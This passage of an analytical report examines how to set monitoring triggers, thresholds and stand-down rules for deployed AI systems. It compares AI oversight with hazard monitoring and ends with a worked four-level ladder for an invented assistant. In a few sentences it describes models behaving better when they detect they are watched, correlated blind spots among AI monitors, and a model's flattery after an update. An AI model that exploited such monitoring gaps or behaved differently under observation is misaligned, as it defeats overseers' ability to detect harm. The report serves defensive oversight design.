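| US memorandum M-25-22 | Not an incident rule | Not an incident rule | Ongoing, with no baseline for a shift in the data |
| AESIA's guide (not binding) | Incident reports, with no deadline of its own | Alerts when an indicator leaves its range | Continuously and periodically, at intervals the provider chooses |

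### Whether the law should contain numbers

Rules with numerical limits are easier to enforce. An inspector can check from two dates whether a company reported within 15 days, but showing that its monitoring was disproportionate takes experts, who may disagree. Numerical limits also make companies easier to compare. Under Article 72, two providers of similar promotion software could set their minimum accuracy at 98 and 85 percent, and both could call their minimum proportionate.

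However, numbers that describe a technology go out of date. If a law had set a passing score on the biology tests that OpenAI now suspects are too easy, the law would treat every new model alike. Amending a law also usually takes longer than revising a test. Deadlines, such as 15 days, stay useful for longer because they don't depend on what a model can do.

Companies can also comply with a numerical limit without serving its purpose. Suppose a law allowed an average error rate of 5 percent. A system with a 2 percent error rate for nine-tenths of its users and a 30 percent rate for the rest would average 4.8 percent and pass. The legislature could add a limit for each group, but then it would have to define the groups. Rules on companion chatbots have a similar loophole, since a short break resets the timer for their reminders.

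Regulators can put some numbers in guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents includes one such number. The law firm Freshfields reports that it is 5 percent of the purchase price, apparently used to judge damage to property. For environmental harm, which has no obvious equivalent to a purchase price, companies would consider how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

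A single threshold also forces a regulator to use the same trigger for reviewing a system and shutting it down. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes this problem in software that checks whether AI agents have drifted from their approved behaviour. A threshold low enough to catch drift early will shut down many agents that are working properly, and a higher one will delay detection. The paper therefore proposes two levels. An agent that exceeds the first is sent to a person for review, and it is taken offline automatically only if it exceeds that level by more than 50%.

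In the paper's simulation, every healthy agent stayed below the first level and every drifting agent passed the second. This is a good result, but the middle band was never needed, so the simulation provides little evidence about the ambiguous cases the band is meant for. Using two levels would still suit a law, which could require a company to investigate at one and suspend the system at the other.

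The most promising compromise is for the law to require each provider to choose and write down its own thresholds, target detection delay and acceptable false alarm rate, and to act when a threshold is crossed. AESIA's list of required documents already covers much of this, including every alert and the range that sets it off. Lugo and Davis likewise recommend that purchasing plans state the triggers for monitoring, retraining and returning to an earlier version. *Open Problems* adds that a company should decide beforehand what happens if it misses its detection target, such as an outside audit, and should record every change to a threshold.

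Providers would have an incentive to choose lenient thresholds. A regulator could counter this by comparing the plans for similar products and asking providers with unusual thresholds to justify them. That would be harder because the EU's template is voluntary, and providers that don't use it may describe their thresholds in ways that can't be compared.

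## What carries over from hazard monitoring to AI

A provider that must choose its own thresholds can start by looking at those others have used. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Measurement | What starts closer watching | What ends it | Running total of exposure | Time allowed for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and fallout | Dose rate in the open | An explosion, a warning, movement, an order or 1 cGy per hour | A rate below 1 cGy per hour, or an order | cGy per platoon | None while fallout is arriving |
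| Air in nuclear workplaces | Radioactive material in the air | A possible intake above 40 DAC-hours in a day | A smaller possible release | DAC-hours per worker | Minutes to a week, depending on the possible dose |
| Earthquakes from injection | Magnitude, sometimes ground velocity | Nothing, because seismometers run from the start; thresholds slow or stop injection | No agreed period after injection | Volume injected, which most thresholds ignore | Hours, at Basel |
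| Vaccines and clinical AI | Illnesses or wrong predictions, against the number expected | A new vaccine; an alarm then starts a check of medical records | A planned number of expected cases | Doses, converted into expected cases | A week for a count, months for confirmation |
| ChatGPT's users | Signs of distress or planned violence | A flag from software | An undisclosed expiry date for safety notes | Hours of continuous use, in some laws | Under an hour for trusted contacts |
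| Capability thresholds | Tests of dangerous abilities | An ability the developer cannot rule out | No stated score or period | Warning signs per account, in some cases | Seconds, before the answer appears |
| AI agents in 2026 | Actions, reasoning and network contact | A capable model with access to tools | No stated condition | None | 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 more to rule out danger |
| The law | Serious incidents | Risk, as the provider judges it | The end of the system's life | None | 2, 10 or 15 days after the provider becomes aware |

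The AI cases allow a fast response, since software can hold back a dangerous answer within seconds. But none has a published threshold for scaling back monitoring comparable to the Army's dose rate or the vaccine researchers' limit on expected cases. Running totals are also rare in AI, where most triggers respond to a single message, test or incident.

### Five kinds of trigger

The triggers in these cases fall into five groups: measurements, outside information, changes in the system, possible severe accidents, and orders. They differ mainly in how early they can fire.

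A measurement is usually the latest trigger, because the hazard has to arrive before anyone can measure it, as happened with fallout and the seizures after MMRV vaccination. Operators still need measurements to catch hazards nobody foresaw, and anyone can check afterwards whether a number crossed its threshold. With AI, that check also depends on how the monitor's instructions are worded, as METR's searches showed.

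Outside information, such as a fallout warning or Hugging Face's disclosure, covers what an operator's own instruments miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The study covers faults in cloud services, so the share may be quite different for harm to users. The figure also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Still, an operator that ignored these reports would have lost its first notice of more than a third of the incidents.

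An operator usually knows in advance when its own system will change. A model update is the closest equivalent in AI to an Army unit on the move, and GPT-4o's flattery began with one. The operator can have extra reviewers ready on the day it releases an update. As with medical devices, this trigger fails if a supplier changes the model without telling the operator.

The possibility of a severe accident can justify continuous monitoring before anything has gone wrong, as with a plutonium glovebox or Astra. A period without incidents doesn't remove this trigger, so the operator of an agent would have to limit the harm that could occur, for example by taking away the agent's internet access.

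An order covers dangers nobody listed, such as rain that concentrates fallout, but someone must have the authority to give it based on a suspicion. OpenAI's newer rule, to pause unless someone can rule out danger, makes such an order much easier to give.

### Where the comparison fails

Triggers carry over to AI fairly well, but the method of adding up exposure does so badly. DAC-hours from different substances can be added together, but there is no agreed way to add a leaked password to an hour of conversation that deepened someone's delusion.

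One answer is to weight each failure by its severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. They warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, which makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 have a severity of 1 and the other has a severity of 10,000. The true average is about 11, but a record of 500 failures has a 61 percent chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case its average is 1. An operator therefore needs separate triggers for frequent small harms and rare large ones.

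Fallout also weakens in a roughly predictable way, whereas an update can suddenly make a model more dangerous. A running total used as evidence that the system is safe therefore has to start again after a major change. Pan and colleagues treat every change to a model, its data or its tools as a possible reason to retest. But a running total of one person's exposure should continue through such changes, because updating a chatbot doesn't undo the 500 hours someone has already spent confiding in it.

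Copies of a model share their faults, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. By contrast, one child's seizure after a vaccination doesn't make another child's more likely. Shared faults also weaken monitoring if the monitors are AI models. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same actions, together they still miss 10 percent. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

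Finally, a model that can tell when people are watching may behave better while they are, whereas radioactive material decays in the same way whether or not anyone measures it. This is a problem for stand-down rules, because good behavior under continuous monitoring may not show how the model will behave when the operator monitors it less. After stepping back, the operator should keep recording everything and sample conversations so that the model can't tell which ones people will read. If the rate of harm then rises, the earlier improvement may have depended on the monitoring.

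### Choosing a unit of exposure

An operator does not need a universal unit of dose if it has a sensible measure of use for each hazard. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, hours spent on tasks or tool calls (the times an agent uses another program), and point out that a count of failures must be divided by such a measure to give a rate.

They show the difference with records from self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left self-driving mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo. Similarly, a list of chatbot incidents without usage figures would make the most popular chatbot look the most dangerous.

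Counting queries (messages to the model) works well for hazards that can arise in a single answer, such as instructions for a weapon, and companies already have this count. It works poorly for agents, because one request may lead to thousands of actions.

User-hours are a suitable measure of exposure for harm that builds up in a person, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, if the company counts hours on sensitive subjects separately. Risk also varies within a conversation. Pan and colleagues describe a study of conversations in which people or programs put pressure on a model. An abrupt shift in meaning sharply raised the chance that the model's answers would become inconsistent.

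Tool calls are easy to count for agents, but measuring incidents per call instead of per task can reverse a trend. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls per task and causes ten incidents in 10,000 tasks, which is one incident per 100,000 calls. A new version also causes ten incidents in 10,000 tasks but makes only 50 calls per task. Its incident rate per call has doubled, although its users are as safe as before. An operator should choose the unit before comparing versions and report at least one measure that stays the same when the agent becomes more efficient.

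### Forecasting rare behavior from the number of queries

A count of queries can also help a developer predict failures that its tests were too small to show. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer the first time might produce a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls that chance the query's elicitation probability.

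Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln *Q* by the same factor.

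Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer that tried each of 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but 100,000 similar queries would probably include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts.

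Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared their forecasts with the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

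Across all the test sizes, 72 percent came that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safe to release.

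The tests are also easier than real use. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a chosen phrase or keyword, which is quick to compute, instead of judging whole answers. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt and that test queries resemble those the model will receive after release. In practice, attackers adapt, and users find purposes that testers did not imagine.

An operator could use even a rough forecast to set a trigger based on cumulative exposure. If tests suggest that the first dangerous answer is likely within a million queries, an assistant with 10 million conversations a week will reach that number in less than a day, so its operator should screen everything from the start. If the forecast is ten billion queries, the operator has years to check the forecast against samples of real traffic.

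### Three proposals from 2026

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* offers the most practical of the recent proposals. Under its guidelines, operators should match monitoring to risk, write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate, and count the alerts that turn out to be wrong. Software may filter out repeated alerts to reduce reviewers' workload, but it must never hide a severe alert or a new type of anomaly.

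The guidelines come from existing standards and research, and nobody has yet tested whether operators who follow them find problems sooner. The paper's evidence is a review of what eleven AI developers have published about their monitoring. Six explicitly describe monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five make only vague commitments. The companies may do more monitoring than they disclose.

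In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose that outside evaluators monitor AI much as drug regulators monitor medicines after approval. They want a separate baseline for each age group, because an overall average can hide a change in a small group. Suppose adults make up 90 percent of users and average 20 minutes a session, while teenagers average 30. If the teenagers' sessions double to an hour, the overall average rises only from 21 to 24 minutes. A baseline for teenagers would reveal the change at once, but the company would have to know or guess its users' ages.

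Williams and Scurrell would escalate cases by severity rather than number. They would give more weight to users who are less able to recognise a chatbot's limits, and to users who can act on its errors, for example by moving money. One grave case could then start an investigation that hundreds of minor ones would not. They also want regulators to add up minor signals to catch harm that accumulates over months. Regulators can do both only if severe cases and accumulated minor signals have separate triggers.

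Their evidence is a survey of publicly documented harms from 2017 to 2026. They describe the factors behind their severity weights as hypotheses that still need testing, and they give no numerical thresholds. The comparison with medicines is also incomplete, because most harms from chatbots have no known background rate.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a program that keeps a running estimate of an AI system's risk. It predicts what the system will do next and calculates a "surprise" score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what happened. It then estimates how much the system's data, hardware and model each contribute to the risk, and compares each estimate with a limit.

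In their example, an assistant gives a doctor a confident answer about two medicines without citing a source. The program had given such an answer a 4 percent chance, so the surprise is −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The program rates the risk from the data at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. Because the rating is also above 0.9, the program chooses the strictest of three responses, turning off an unreliable source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

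The graded response is a good idea, but the example doesn't test it, because Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers themselves. They prove many mathematical guarantees, each of which depends on conditions such as how rarely the ratings understate the true risk. They also propose a sensible experiment, deliberately damaging one part of a system and checking that only the matching rating rises, but they report no results.

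The surprise threshold in the example would also cause many false alarms. If the 4 percent prediction is correct, 4 percent of normal answers would exceed the threshold. At 10 million conversations a week, that would be 400,000 false alarms a week. An operator could set a higher threshold using data from a period of normal use, as Banerjee and Raju suggest.

The "risk budget" caps the estimated risk at each moment. Unlike a soldier's dose limit, it is not used up by past exposure, so a system could stay just below the cap for ten years, however much harm it did in total. The example also has no rule for undoing the stricter settings once the rating has fallen.

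### A four-level ladder for the invented assistant

The invented assistant can show how several triggers and a stand-down rule would work together. About 100 of its 10 million weekly conversations are harmful, so its weekly sample of 20,000 contains 0.2 harmful ones on average. The numbers in this ladder are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Level | What the company examines | It moves up when | It moves down when |
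|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random 20,000 of each week's recorded conversations | The sample contains two or more harmful ones | – |
| 2 | Another 300,000 from the same week, within a day | It finds eight or more harmful ones | It finds fewer than eight |
| 3 | Every conversation, within minutes | Six or more harmful ones occur in an hour | Two full weeks pass without an update, each with at most 130 harmful conversations |
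| 4 | Every conversation, with the previous version of the model restored | – | Engineers have found the cause, and the repaired model passes a test based on the recorded failures |

Some events take the company straight to Level 3: a model update, a credible outside report of a death, an order from the head of safety, or a dangerous ability that tests cannot rule out. In the last case, two quiet weeks are not enough to step down, because the model still has the ability.

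If nothing has changed, Level 1 gives a false alarm about once every 57 weeks. If the rate of harm rises tenfold, it has a 59 percent chance of giving an alarm each week, so the alarm takes 1/0.59 ≈ 1.7 weeks on average, during which about 1,700 harmful conversations take place.

At Level 2, the company uses the complete record to check the alarm. At the normal rate, 300,000 conversations contain three harmful ones on average, and eight or more only about 1 percent of the time. Chance alone would therefore take the company from Level 1 to Level 3 about once in 90 years. If the rate rose tenfold, the larger sample would contain about 30 harmful conversations and almost certainly confirm the problem. The check takes a day, during which about 140 more harmful conversations occur.

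Now suppose the company was already at Level 3 when harmful conversations rose from about 0.6 an hour to about six. An alarm triggered by six harmful conversations in an hour would sound after a little under two hours on average, when about 11 had taken place. It would give a false alarm only about once in 160 weeks. Of the 1,700 harmful conversations that occur before the Level 1 alarm, about 170 would have happened at the normal rate, so continuous monitoring would prevent about 1,500 if the company restored the old model as soon as the alarm sounded.

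That saving depends on an accurate screen. If the software also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it produces about 60 false flags an hour, and five or six extra harmful conversations are too few to stand out from the normal variation. If the company counted flags daily and accepted one false alarm every 57 weeks, it would wait about a day and a half for an alarm, and about 200 harmful conversations would occur in that time. A second check of every flagged conversation could restore most of the lost speed.

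The calculations also assume that harmful conversations occur independently. Pan and colleagues found that this assumption can mislead. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 percent a month, but its events varied about twice as much as independent ones would, so the fall could have been due to chance. Suppose the assistant's harm came in bursts, with 1,000 harmful conversations in one week out of ten and none in the others. The average would still be 100 a week, but Level 1 would raise an alarm about once every 17 weeks instead of every 57. Those alarms would reflect real bursts, so the company should investigate them instead of raising the threshold.

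The stand-down rule is much more sensitive than the weekly sample. With a limit of 130, the company would almost always pass the two-week check at the normal rate of harm, but only about 0.3 percent of the time if harm were still 50 percent above normal. A weekly sample would detect an increase of that size in only 4 percent of weeks.

To track harm that accumulates at the normal rate, the company could also run the Level 2 check after every 100 million conversations, which takes ten weeks. The check would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, and by then about 1,000 people would have had a harmful conversation. Someone would have to decide whether that number is tolerable, even though the rate had not changed.

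Level 3 requires the company to examine 500 times as many conversations as Level 1. If it updates its model every two months and each update triggers two weeks at Level 3, it monitors continuously for 12 weeks a year, or 23 percent of the time. That would catch faults that updates cause, as long as they appear within two weeks, but not an attack in a month without an update. Under this rule, a company that updates its model every ten days would have to monitor continuously all year or update less often, because each new update would come before the previous two weeks ended.
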